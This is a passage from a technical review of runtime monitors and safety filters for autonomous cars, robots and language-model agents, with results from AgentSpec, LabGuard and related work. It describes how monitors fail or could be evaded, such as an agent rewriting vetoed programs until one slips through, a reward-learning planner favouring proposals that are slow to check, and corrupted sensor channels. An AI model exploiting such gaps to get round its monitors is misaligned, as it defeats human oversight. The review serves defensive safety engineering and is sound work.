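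Each run lasted 100 simulated seconds or until a crash. Without the monitor, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash; with it, 1 of 800 did. The simulator determined what counted as a crash, so this safety measure doesn't depend on the monitor. But the adversarial planner accounted for 200 of the 210 crashes without the monitor, crashing in every run, while the ordinary planner crashed in 10 of 200 runs. The one crash with the monitor happened because it could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead and detected one in its own lane too late.

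The table shows results for a single lane with one decision per second and 50 runs per row. The strictest version of the monitor always required the distance the car would need at top speed behind a stationary vehicle.

| Planner | Monitor | Crashes | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | none | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| ordinary | worst-case distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
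| ordinary | required distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| ordinary | required distance, speeds up if far behind | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| adversarial | none | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| adversarial | worst-case distance | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| adversarial | required distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| adversarial | required distance, speeds up if far behind | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |

Both planners were safe under the strictest monitor, but the ordinary one covered only 80 m in 100 seconds, while the adversarial one covered 1.34 km. The monitor does not intervene when it detects no vehicle ahead, so performance depended on what each planner proposed in that situation. The ordinary planner slowed to a halt, while the adversarial one always tried to go faster.

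The version that speeds the car up overrides many safe proposals to make better progress, and a version for several lanes also moves the car into the lane on its right when that lane is free. These monitors are deliberately not transparent, so the share of actions they change does not measure how often they veto unsafe proposals.

Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker to confirm that the monitor orders the car to slow down whenever the gap is too small. Their evidence that slowing down then prevents a collision comes from the simulation, not from a proof. On average, the monitor added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per run, or about 0.03 seconds per decision.

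A car can also fail its task without hitting anything. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car checkpoints to visit, zones to avoid and a limited fuel budget, then injected faults into the planner's commands. Their monitor predicts the result of following a command for several steps. If the car would become unsafe or unable to complete the mission, the monitor rejects the command, and the fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. The table compares this monitor with three alternatives, with 108 runs for each.

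| Monitor | Missions completed | Rate of restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, for driving safety only | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| mission rules, current state only | 44% | 29% | 30.3 |
| mission rules with look-ahead | 73% | 15% | 5.4 |

The monitor that checked only the current state intervened most often but achieved almost nothing, because by the time it detected a problem, the mission often could not be saved. Looking one step ahead raised the completion rate to 52%, and looking four steps ahead raised it to 72%. In runs without faults, the look-ahead monitor rejected 1% to 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Its check took 0.08 milliseconds per step.

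The planner in these runs followed fixed rules. In a smaller test with a learned planner and 36 runs per method, the monitor raised the completion rate from 28% to 75%. Tsai and Hariri also report violations for unmonitored runs, so their figures do not depend on the monitor's alarms. However, the benchmark and the monitor use the same mission rules.

In all 30 of the monitor's failed missions, the fallback had taken over but could not save the mission. In 24 of them, the car also failed to drive safely. This suggests that a design-time certificate was missing. The monitor checks where the planner's command would lead, but not whether the fallback could still succeed after the first step. A better detector would not have been enough in these cases, because the fallback was too weak for the situations it had to handle.

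*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing a monitor's rules by hand. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and a response, which can be to stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, ask the user or have the language model reconsider. For example, a rule can require the user's approval for any transfer to someone outside the family.

They tested it on a self-driving system in eight scenarios that had led to traffic offences, collisions or unfinished journeys. With rules from earlier work on the same scenarios, every run complied. The pass rate measures how the car behaved, not the number of alarms, but the test covers only situations that already had rules. They also don't report the rate of intervention.

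When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, the car passed five of the eight scenarios. One of these rules made the car stop suddenly if it detected an obstacle within five metres. At a braking rate of 5 m/s², a car can stop in that distance only if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) or slower, so at higher speeds the rule would act too late.

### Tests with robots and software agents

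Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. Without the monitor, the robot carried out 79% of the dangerous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, the highest rate of any category. With the monitor, it carried out no dangerous tasks in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

Tasks counted as dangerous if the benchmark labeled them so, so the measure doesn't depend on the monitor. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only on objects listed as allowed to get wet, prevented 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks. The results are good evidence that the monitor can enforce such rules, but weaker evidence that people can anticipate the hazards of a real kitchen. Here they report task completion,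 not the number of interventions.

Laboratories already have safety rules written in ordinary language. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate these rules in advance into checks that run between a robot's controller and its arm. For example, one rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite. If the controller proposes to pour one into the other, the check blocks the movement. Other checks adjust movements that are too fast or that bring a joint too close to its limit. These adjustments borrow the idea of a control-barrier filter, but Yang, Ji and colleagues do not claim that they provide its guarantee.

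The main published result is a fall in unsafe events from 39.5%, with rules that a general language model translated, to 23.8% with the full LabGuard system. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference shows the benefit of better translation, not of adding a monitor.

Yang and colleagues compared monitored and unmonitored robots on 14 simulated tasks. The monitor changed at most 0.42% of the controller's commands, and completion rates rose by between 0.6 and 13.4 percentage points. The largest rise was for heating a liquid, from 33.3% to 46.7%, although results for this task also varied by about 10 points between sets of runs. The monitor logged the violations, so there is no count for the unmonitored robots and no way to tell how many violations the monitor prevented.

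A separate pouring test, with a deliberately weak controller, does include that comparison. The monitor changed 3.2% of commands, the completion rate rose from 10% to 40%, and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run. Yang and colleagues call the scoring independent of the monitor, but according to their appendix, they replayed the runs through a checker built from the same compiled monitors. The score therefore also misses any hazard that the checks cannot detect.

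The most informative safety test of LabGuard uses 100 scripted scenarios, of which 70 are unsafe by design. LabGuard caught 41 of the 70 and raised false alarms in 7 of the 30 safe scenarios. With correct human translations of the rules, the same monitor caught 54, so faulty translation accounted for 13 of its 29 misses. The other 16 required kinds of check that it does not have, such as tracking the heat that a reaction releases.

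Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs programs. Given 750 risky instructions, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's monitor flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The 333 include 58 that the researchers allowed as harmless after inspecting the flagged programs as a user would.

Wang and colleagues report a detection rate of over 90%. The published counts support this only if one leaves out another 58 programs, in two categories where the monitor flagged nothing. They say the agent had not written the intended flaw into those programs. Since the researchers made these judgements themselves, the measure is only partly independent. The test also included no ordinary programming tasks, so it gives no success rate or false-block rate for useful work.

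The rules did much worse on programs that leak secrets indirectly, for instance through their running time, flagging only 3 of 25. AgentSpec's conditions are fixed code, so submitting the same program again does not change the verdict. But an agent that rewrites its program after each veto may eventually produce an unsafe version that they do not flag. In the terms of Wan and colleagues, the permitted set contains unsafe programs before the agent proposes anything, so the monitor is not setwise sound.

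Evaluating a condition took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for the software agent, whose tasks took 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the household robot, whose tasks took 9.82 seconds. These times exclude the slowest responses: waiting for the user to approve an action and having the language model reconsider it.

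## Whether the check delays the system

Instantaneity requires the monitor to answer within the same step, however long that step lasts. In the theory, the check takes no time. On a computer, it may take a microsecond, or a second or more if the monitor consults a large language model, and the car keeps moving during the check.

### When the check fits within the step

Suppose the car applies a new command at the end of every 0.1-second step. If the planner and the monitor finish early, the command waits until then, so a faster check would gain nothing. The check therefore causes no delay that matters as long as

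worst-case planning time + worst-case checking time ≤ length of the step.

Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, give a more detailed condition for a monitor that exchanges messages with the system:

t > δ_S + 2δ_C + δ_E.

Here t is the time between clock ticks, δ_S is the longest the system takes to report an action and process the reply, δ_C is the longest a message takes in either direction, and δ_E is the longest the monitor takes to decide. If the car's planner takes up to 60 milliseconds and each message up to 5, the monitor must always decide in less than 30 milliseconds, so an average of 20 is not enough if the check occasionally takes 96.

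The monitor can do some of its work before the planner proposes an action. A monitor like that of Wan and colleagues can compute the set of permitted actions while the planner is still choosing. It then only has to test whether the proposed action is in the set. Each step therefore needs enough time for the longer of the two computations plus this short test, instead of for both computations one after the other.

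Designers can also do some of the computation before deployment instead of while driving. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares how three kinds of safety filter divide this computation. A filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the viable states of a continuous system, only evaluates a function that engineers computed in advance. A control-barrier filter solves a small optimisation problem with a single constraint on the next command. A predictive filter plans a sequence of backup commands at every step, which avoids computing the safe set in advance but requires the most computation while the system runs.

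### When the check overruns

The designer has to decide in advance what the system releases if a step ends without a verdict. A timer outside the monitor can release the fallback's command, which must already be waiting. For the car, this command is full braking, which is safe because the monitor passed the previous proposal only after establishing that braking would still work afterwards. A predictive filter can likewise continue with the backup plan it found in the previous step. For a transfer under the spending cap, the timer releases a no-op, and the planner can propose the transfer again. An overrun may therefore cause a false block, but not a miss.

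Releasing the proposal by default would be less disruptive, but it would turn every overrun into an approval. The monitor would then be sound only if it could check every bad proposal in time, and usually nobody has shown that it can. Overruns are also unlikely to be spread evenly. Hublet and colleagues found that their monitor was slowest when many events occurred within a short time, which may be when a check matters most. A planner that learns from rewards might also learn to favour proposals that are slow to check, because the system would release them.

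Repeating the last approved command is no safer. In the earlier example of the car 43 m from the obstacle, the monitor could approve an acceleration at the first step, but repeating it at the second would have made a collision unavoidable. The system should also discard a verdict that arrives after its step has ended, because the verdict applies to a state the car has already left.

### What a delay costs the car

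With a delay of d seconds before the brakes take hold, a car that holds its speed v in the meantime needs

vd + v²/(2·5)

metres to stop. At 20 m/s and with a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is 6 + 40 = 46 m. The state 43 m from the obstacle is therefore no longer viable. The car would have 37 m left when it began to brake and would hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

The 3 m to spare at that point allow a delay of at most 0.15 seconds. Some of that margin is used up even if every check finishes on time. If the car measures its position at the start of a step and applies the resulting command at the end, the delay is 0.1 seconds and the stopping distance is 42 m. The planner would cause this delay even without a monitor, but the monitor's model has to include it.

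The calculation also depends on what the car does during the delay. If the last released command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², then after 0.3 seconds the car has covered 6.1 m and is travelling at 20.6 m/s, so it needs 48.5 m in all to stop. Bombarda and colleagues used a required distance that assumes this worse case in their highway tests.

A monitor that accounts for the delay is still sound, but it has to veto earlier. At 20 m/s, it must make the car start braking at 46 m instead of 40 m, so it rejects some proposals that a faster monitor could have allowed.

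### Measured checking times

For rules that a small automaton can check, the monitor takes very little time. Pinisetty and colleagues tested their synchronous monitor on programs written in SCCharts, a graphical language for safety-critical systems, including one with the rule S1. They ran each program five times on a 1 GHz embedded processor, with random inputs for 1,000 ticks each time. The monitor increased the average running time by 12% to 39%. It added about 0.1 microseconds per tick when it had no rules to enforce, and 1.1 microseconds in the largest test, a pacemaker connected to a simulated faulty heart. The percentage increase was generally smaller for larger programs, although the monitor added more time per tick.

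For the later pacemaker study, Pinisetty and colleagues ran 100,000 ticks, or 100 seconds of simulated time, on an 800 MHz processor. With a complex model of the heart, a monitor for one rule increased the running time by 0.67% to 1.42%. With a simple model, the increase was 7% to 10%, mainly because the program had much less other computation to do. A monitor for two rules together increased the running time by 4.6% with the complex model and 25% with the simple one. The 4.6% increase was about twice the sum of the increases from enforcing each rule alone, so the increase for several rules can't be estimated by adding up their separate increases.

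The longest tick without a monitor took 583 microseconds, and adding a monitor changed this by less than about 0.5%. Because the study treats the heart and the pacemaker as black boxes, the figure comes from random simulation, not from a proof. Pinisetty and colleagues round the 583 microseconds up to the tick length of one millisecond.

Hublet and colleagues' monitor, WhyEnf, enforces much richer rules, which can refer to any number of users and data items and can set deadlines. They tested it on six rules based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by replaying a log of 5,630 events that a real system had produced over 515 days. They sped up the replay until the monitor could barely keep pace. One rule, which closely resembles the assistant's revocation rule, allows the system to use personal data only if the user has consented and has not since revoked consent, or if there is another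 legal ground.

The table gives averages per tick or event. For the pacemaker, the ranges cover both heart models. The step lengths for WhyEnf are how long one day of the log lasted in the fastest replay that met the timing condition.

| Monitor | Average time for the check | Longest measured check | Length of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCCharts programs | 0.1–1.1 µs | – | – |
| pacemaker, one rule | 0.3–0.7 µs | – | 1 ms |
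| pacemaker, two rules | 1.2–2.4 µs | – | 1 ms |
| WhyEnf, deletion within 30 days | 0.19 ms | 19 ms | 27 ms |
| WhyEnf, consent | 20 ms | 96 ms | 216 ms |

WhyEnf is fast enough for an office system but not for the car, whose monitor must respond in less than 30 milliseconds. The researchers had no access to the system that produced the log, so they assumed that its reaction time and the communication time were small.

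The time per check may also grow as the trace gets longer. On artificial traces, WhyEnf's average for the consent rule rose from 1.8 milliseconds with 100 time points to 12 milliseconds with 25,600. A worst case measured in a short test may therefore be too low for a system that runs for months. The older tool EnfPoly stayed below 0.2 milliseconds throughout, but it supports fewer rules and cannot act on its own when a deadline arrives. A finite-state monitor avoids this growth because it stores only its current state.

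### Monitors that call a large model

Some rules require a monitor that can interpret images or language. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys monitors for robots whose planners turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. Monitors that use a large model to inspect the robot's behaviour make about one check a second, while simple geometric filters make about 100. Li and colleagues point out that the time needed to diagnose a problem may cause the collision the diagnosis was meant to prevent. For a car travelling at 20 m/s, a one-second check raises the stopping distance from 40 to 60 m, so the car could not stop in time for a pedestrian who steps out 50 m ahead, even if the monitor's verdict is correct.

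A common way to avoid this delay, according to the survey, is to run two loops at different speeds. In the slow loop, a language model translates an instruction such as "Stay away from laptops" into a formula that sets a minimum distance between the robot's hand and any laptop. In the fast loop, a small filter enforces that distance at every step without consulting the language model.

The fast loop applies the last rule it received, which may be out of date. If someone puts a laptop on the table, the robot's hand may reach it before the slow loop has recognised it. A designer can avoid this by having the fast loop keep the hand clear of every new object until the slow loop has identified it, much as Corsi and colleagues' shield treats unseen space as blocked. The robot then hesitates more often, because here too the system compensates for the delay by vetoing actions earlier.

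A slow check is usually harmless for the assistant. An email can go out a second late, and AgentSpec's checks took milliseconds in tasks that lasted many seconds. A slow check can do harm when the action is time-dependent, such as a share order.

### When the state changes between the check and the effect

Even if a check is correct and finishes on time, the state may change before the action takes effect. Suppose the assistant, under the cap of 500 euros a day per recipient, proposes two transfers of 300 euros to the same landlord at almost the same moment. If two copies of the monitor handle them in parallel, both may read a total of zero and approve the transfers, so the landlord receives 600 euros. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The monitor can prevent it by checking and recording each transfer in a single operation, so that the first 300 euros are added to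 the total before the second transfer is checked.

Hublet and colleagues call the general requirement synchronisation, which means that the monitor must observe events in the order the system performs them. This is harder to guarantee for events that the monitor cannot control. For example, the user may revoke permission after the monitor has approved an email but before the mail server sends it. To enforce the revocation rule strictly, the check must happen at the last point where the system can still stop the email, and no revocation may occur between that check and the sending.

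Robots have a similar problem when the planner produces a sequence of future movements at once. Li and colleagues note that some planners do this from a single observation, which makes the motion smoother. If the monitor checks the sequence only at the start, the later movements rely on an outdated observation of the room, so the monitor should check each movement again just before the robot makes it.

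The physical world keeps changing while a monitor checks an action, so the monitor has to make sure the action is safe in every state that could exist by the time the action takes effect. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that detects a pedestrian and has a known reaction time. The car has to choose an action that is safe for every position the pedestrian could reach in that time.

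### When observations arrive late

Sensors and data links also take time, so the monitor may receive each observation several steps late. If the obstacle is stationary, the monitor can often correct for this delay. With an exact model of the car, it can calculate the car's current position from the commands it has released since the last observation. It cannot calculate a pedestrian's current position this way, because the pedestrian may have walked in any direction.

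Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the worst-case delay into the safety game. If observations are δ steps late, the monitor's choice depends on the last observed state and the δ actions released since. An action is safe only if the monitor can still keep the rule whatever the environment did during those steps. Solving this game directly takes a lot of computation because the number of cases grows exponentially with the delay, so the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time. If the monitor cannot keep the rule from a state with a delay of one step, it cannot do so with a delay of two, so the algorithm can discard that state before increasing the delay.

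The monitor also has to choose a replacement for an unsafe action without access to the current state. It can favor actions that lead to states in which the system could tolerate a long delay, or actions that lead to states many steps away from any violation. In either case, the monitor averages over all the states the system might be in. Cano Córdoba and colleagues report that the second method led to almost as few interventions as the first and took less computation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, describes the same approach both for shields that list the safe actions before the planner chooses and for those that correct its choice afterwards. It also tests the approach on collisions with pedestrians and other cars.

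The tests used a driving simulator and a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights, and in the other, a car approached a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The pedestrian could move 1 m in any direction during each half-second step, so with a delay of three steps, the monitor had to allow for a pedestrian up to 3 m from the last observed position. The longer the delay, the earlier the monitor made the car brake. It also switched on and off several times during a run, because the worst case it had allowed for often did not happen.

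There were no collisions, but the pedestrian monitor occasionally reached states where it had no safe action, which should be impossible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. The rule was not broken in those runs, but the proof does not cover them.

Computing the pedestrian monitor took 0.8 seconds without a delay, and 9, 34 and 119 seconds for delays of one, two and three steps. This happens before the car drives, so it does not lengthen the check. The guarantee holds only if the delay stays within the assumed maximum. If a data link takes four steps when the designer allowed for three, the pedestrian may be somewhere the monitor has ruled out.

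### When the rule is broken between two steps

A monitor that checks the state only at each step may miss what happens between steps. At 20 m/s, the car moves 2 m per step. It could be 1 m in front of a thin barrier at one step and 1 m beyond it at the next, so checking only these two positions would find no collision.

One solution is to check the whole path between steps before releasing the command. Another is to let the monitor act between steps, as Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) do in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*. They write rules as hybrid automata, which combine a finite set of modes with equations for how quantities such as speed and distance change within each mode. At every tick, the monitor calculates how the system will develop until the next one. If the system would leave the limits of its current mode, the monitor inserts an action at the moment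 this would happen.

One example is a cruise controller that must stay more than 10 m behind the car ahead. The controller issues one command a second and keeps accelerating when it should not. The automaton allows acceleration only while the gap is more than 100 m. The gap falls below this limit 5.22 seconds into the run, so the monitor inserts a command to hold the speed without waiting for the next tick. At 10.67 seconds, when the gap is 70 m, it inserts a command to slow down. It also delays one command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, until the gap is large enough.

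This changes what instantaneity means. The monitor still responds at every tick, but it may release more actions than it receives. It may also respond with a placeholder and release the proposed action later. The placeholder lets the previous command continue, so it is not a neutral action for a moving car.

The example shows that the method works, but not that it was needed there. The inserted commands enforced the modes' limits of 100 m and 70 m, well above the 10 m that the rule requires, and waiting for the next tick would have reduced the gap by only a few metres. The monitor took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, and Sarwar and colleagues do not report a worst case. They tested one simulated scenario, and the method works only for types of hybrid automaton whose future states an algorithm can calculate.

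### Running the monitor in parallel with release

A designer can remove the wait by releasing each action immediately and checking it in the background. If the monitor finds a violation, it stops the system or takes corrective action. This cannot prevent the first violation, because the action takes effect before the monitor reaches a verdict. If the assistant sends a forbidden email every half-second and each verdict takes two seconds, at least four emails leave before the monitor stops it.

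Hublet and colleagues build this limit into their model. When a system reports an action only after performing it, the monitor can trigger further actions but cannot suppress the reported one. For example, a user may ask a company to delete data that it has already shared with a third party. The monitor cannot undo the sharing, so the rule requires the company to notify the third party within 30 days. The notification may limit further use of the data.

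With a safety margin, parallel monitoring can be sound for rules about running totals. Suppose the cap is 1,000 euros, each transfer is at most 50 euros, and at most four transfers can leave before the verdict on the first of them arrives. The total can overshoot the monitor's stopping point by at most 200 euros. A monitor that stops the assistant once the total passes 800 euros therefore keeps the total within the cap, but it also blocks some transfers that the cap allows. The revocation rule cannot have a margin, because a single email breaks it. For such rules, the system has to wait for the verdict before it releases the action.

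### Filters on streamed text

Chat services often display an answer while the language model is still generating it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A filter that checks each token as it is generated has to pass or stop it before the rest of the answer exists.

Suppose a rule allows an answer to name two household chemicals that produce a poisonous gas together only if it later warns against mixing them. When the second name arrives, the filter must either hold it back or release it without knowing whether the warning will follow, as with a payment that the planner may or may not confirm later. If the rule required the warning to come first, the filter could enforce it without delay.

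The filter can also hold back some of the text. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a buffer of 25 tokens delays the answer by half a second and resolves cases where the warning follows within those 25 tokens. A longer buffer resolves more cases but makes the reader wait longer.

If a language model produces 50 tokens a second, a filter that takes 100 milliseconds to check each token would slow the answer to 10 tokens a second. If the filter checks five tokens at a time, it can keep up, but the reader receives the text in small groups and slightly later. If the service displays tokens without waiting for the filter, this is parallel monitoring again. The filter can still remove text from the screen, but the reader may already have read it.

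Stopping the stream is usually safe, because silence breaks no rule about what an answer may contain, but stopping partway through a sentence can change its meaning. "Take two tablets every four hours, but never more than eight a day" is dangerous if it ends after "hours". Under a rule that every dose must come with its daily maximum, a filter that has released the first half of the sentence cannot just stop. Like the car's monitor, it needs a safe way to continue, so it must either have the second half ready or hold back the first half until the second arrives.

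This difficulty arises only where each token takes effect as it appears. When the model writes an email or the details of a transfer, nothing leaves the system until the assistant sends the email or makes the transfer, so the monitor can check the complete text first.

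## States the monitor cannot see and actions it cannot block

A monitor that responds in time can still pass a bad action if it cannot observe what makes the action bad. The car travelling at 20 m/s, for example, needs 40 m to stop on a dry road and 50 m on a wet one. If it is now 51 m from the obstacle, coasting for one more step would leave it 49 m, which is enough only on the dry road. A monitor that cannot tell whether the road is wet must make the same decision in both cases, so it either passes a disastrous action on the wet road or refuses a harmless one on the dry road.

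### When two states look alike

Most sensors give at least some information about the road, and Wan and colleagues prove a limit on what any monitor can do with it. They compare the monitor's observations in two states using the total-variation distance δ, the largest gap between the states in the probability of any event the monitor could observe. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution in both states, and 1 if they always reveal the true state.

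Let α be the risk, on the wet road, that the monitor's permitted set contains a non-viable action, which is the quantity that setwise soundness limits. Let β be the rate at which the monitor refuses to let the car coast on the dry road. Three steps link α and β:

1. On the wet road, coasting is not viable. Whenever the permitted set contains coasting, it contains a non-viable action, so the monitor permits coasting there with a probability of at most α.
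2. The monitor's decision depends only on its observations and perhaps on random choices of its own. The probability that it permits coasting can therefore differ between the two roads by at most δ, so on the dry road it is at most α + δ.
3. The monitor refuses coasting on the dry road the rest of the time, so β is at least 1 − α − δ.

In other words,

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.2 and α = 0.01, the monitor must block coasting on a dry road at least 79% of the time. It would block exactly 79% if its sensor reported "clearly dry" on 21% of dry roads and 1% of wet ones, gave the same ambiguous reading the rest of the time, and the monitor allowed coasting only after a "clearly dry" report.

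Other sensors with the same δ do worse. For example, a sensor that reports "dry" on 60% of dry roads and 40% of wet ones also has a δ of 0.2. To keep the risk at 0.01, the monitor could allow coasting after at most one in 40 "dry" reports, chosen at random, so it would refuse coasting on 98.5% of dry roads.

The distance δ covers everything the monitor observes before it decides, so more readings can increase δ. For one common model, in which the readings depend linearly on the state and have independent Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that their upper limit on δ grows with the square root of the number of readings. If two possible positions of the obstacle differ by 1 m and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 m, δ is at most 0.05 after one reading and at most 0.2 after 16. At ten readings a second, those 16 readings take 1.6 seconds, during which the car travels 32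 m.

The monitor can also test the state, for instance by braking lightly to find out how well the tyres grip. The inequality then applies to the observations from the test. If no available test distinguishes the two states, δ remains 0, and the risk and the refusal rate add up to at least 1 however long the monitor waits. Wan and colleagues do not claim this special case as new. Control theorists had long required that two histories a supervisor cannot tell apart never need conflicting decisions.

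### Staying safe without knowing the state

The inequality limits how often the monitor can pass one particular action. It does not prevent the car from driving safely, because the monitor can often avoid the question. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- **Exclude the ambiguity at design time.** If the car runs only in a covered hall, the road is never wet and coasting is safe. The claim that the road is never wet then becomes part of the design-time proof, and the monitor gives no protection if it is false.
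- **Pass only actions that are viable in every possible state.** At 51 m, braking at about 2 m/s² or harder leaves enough room on either road, so the monitor can pass it without knowing which road the car is on.
- **Use the fallback.** If there is a vehicle beside the car but the monitor cannot tell on which side, and the planner proposes only lane changes, no proposal is viable in both cases. The monitor then brakes in the current lane.

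These cover the possibilities for a monitor that must be right in every state it cannot rule out. A designer may instead accept a small risk, and the inequality then gives the lowest refusal rate possible at that level of risk.

Better sensors let such a monitor pass more actions, because each action has to be viable in fewer possible states. They do not make the monitor safer, because it already required actions to be viable in the states that the better sensors rule out.

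For the assistant, unseen state leads only to false blocks. Suppose it must never make a transfer that takes a couple's joint spending above 1,000 euros a month, and the monitor sees the partner's card payments a day late. A transfer of 300 euros is legal if the partner has spent 500 and illegal if the partner has spent 800. Blocking it keeps the rule in both cases, but is a false block in the first.

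The car needs a fallback that works in every state the monitor cannot rule out, and there may not be one. If the road might also be icy, the car may be able to brake at only 2 m/s² and would then need 100 m to stop. At 51 m from the obstacle, braking might not stop it in time, so the monitor should have begun to slow the car before it came within 100 m.

### Faults that the planner and the monitor share

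A monitor is most useful when it detects what the planner has missed, which is less likely if both rely on the same sensor. For example, the planner may use a camera that misses one obstacle in 100, and the monitor a radar that also misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both sensors miss only one obstacle in 10,000. If the monitor uses the planner's camera instead, it misses every obstacle that the planner misses, and the rate is one in 100.

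Planners increasingly rely on world models, learned models that predict the consequences of an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose internal state loses the position of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and the robot may be unable to stop by the time the error becomes apparent. A monitor that tests the plan with the same model would find the same clear path. The survey warns that shared representations and training data can make the prediction and its evaluation fail together, so the value of a check depends on how independent it is of the prediction.

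A monitor that shares the planner's internal state can be worse than one that shares its camera. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations may be equivalent for predicting rewards but differ in something that determines which action is safe. A model trained on rewards may discard that difference. A monitor that reads only the model's internal state then has a δ of 0 between the two situations, even if they differ in the camera image.

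A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. Two cameras are both useless in fog, and two detectors trained on the same images may both miss an object absent from those images. The safety argument for the monitor's state estimate therefore has to include the probability that both fail together.

### When someone corrupts the measurements

Random sensor errors occur at a rate that engineers can measure and include in their risk estimate. If someone else controls the sensor, its errors may have no such rate. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in radio access networks, the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations. A learned controller shifts traffic between cells, and a monitor switches control to a verified fallback when the load gets too close to its limit. Many of the monitor's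 measurements come from phones, which the operator does not control.

Suppose that up to q measurement channels may be wrong in any way and the others are exact. The monitor must leave the learned controller alone as long as the load is within a set range. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining measurements would still determine the state after the removal of any 2q channels. (The "only if" half also assumes that the controller can bring about the states that the monitor confuses.)

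Three sensors that each measure the car's distance to the obstacle meet this condition for q = 1, since any one of them is enough to determine the distance. If one is wrong, the other two still agree, so the monitor can use their reading. With only two sensors, the monitor cannot determine which of two conflicting readings is right. In the network, the measurements need not duplicate each other, because the monitor can infer one quantity from the history of others.

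The monitor needs only the part of the state that its rule concerns. In Al-Eryani's model of six cells in a ring, a monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to determine every cell's load, two if its rule concerned a single cell, and three if its rule concerned only the total load. With a rule about three of the cells, it could still tolerate only one.

Measurements that outsiders cannot influence help more. If these trusted channels are enough to determine the relevant state, the monitor can tolerate errors in all the other channels at once. In the model, three trusted counters inside the base stations were enough, and they raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six. With only two trusted counters, the monitor tolerated two corrupted channels if the counters were in neighbouring cells but one if they were far apart. Al-Eryani warns that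 another network might give the opposite result.

Where the condition fails, the monitor can check every state that fits the measurements and call the fallback if any of them is too close to the limit. In a simulation, this kept the load at or below 58% of the limit, while a monitor that relied on a single matching estimate never intervened and let the load exceed the limit. However, whoever controls the corrupted channels can make the safer monitor call the fallback at will, so the network stays safe but loses the benefit of the learned controller.

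The condition is exact only when measurements have no noise. With noise, it is still necessary but no longer sufficient, and safety holds only with some probability. The computed number of tolerable channels is also sensitive to small errors in the model. When Al-Eryani estimated the model from data, an error of a fraction of a percent changed this number by a factor of three.

Al-Eryani shows that a monitor with no trusted channel cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel. This applies to a monitor that reads only software agents' own messages, so the assistant's monitor should learn of a revocation from the user rather than from the planner's summary of the user's message.

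### Actions that the monitor can only observe

Even a monitor with complete information cannot block every action. Basin and colleagues divide actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and only observable ones, which it cannot. In the two rules they use to show the difference, a clock tick marks each unit of time, and the monitor cannot prevent these ticks.

One rule forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can block every login until enough ticks have passed. The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three ticks, the trace is still legal, because the delivery may come before the fourth tick. If the fourth tick comes first, it breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block it. The monitor could block all requests, but then it would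 not be transparent, because it would also block requests that would have been followed by a delivery in time.

Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so being a safety property is no longer enough. Let P be the rule, O the set of only observable actions, and U the set of traces that can occur, including unfinished ones. Basin and colleagues replace the usual definition of safety with this one:

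for every σ ∈ U with σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i] does not end in an action from O and, for every continuation β, σ[..i]β ∉ P ∩ U.

The action that first puts a violation beyond repair must therefore be one that the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues prove that a monitor which can only stop the system can enforce a rule exactly when the rule meets this condition, the empty trace is legal, and an algorithm can decide which finite traces still have a legal continuation. (They also assume that an algorithm can decide which finite traces can occur.)

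The revocation rule passes this test because an email completes each violation, and the monitor can block emails. A rule against sending emails in the hour before a revocation would fail, because the user's revocation completes the violation after the email has already been sent.

Rules about repairing mistakes can be impossible to enforce for the same reason. In another example from Basin and colleagues, after a failure a system must undo its steps in reverse order before it does anything else. A second failure during this process breaks the rule, and no monitor can prevent a failure.

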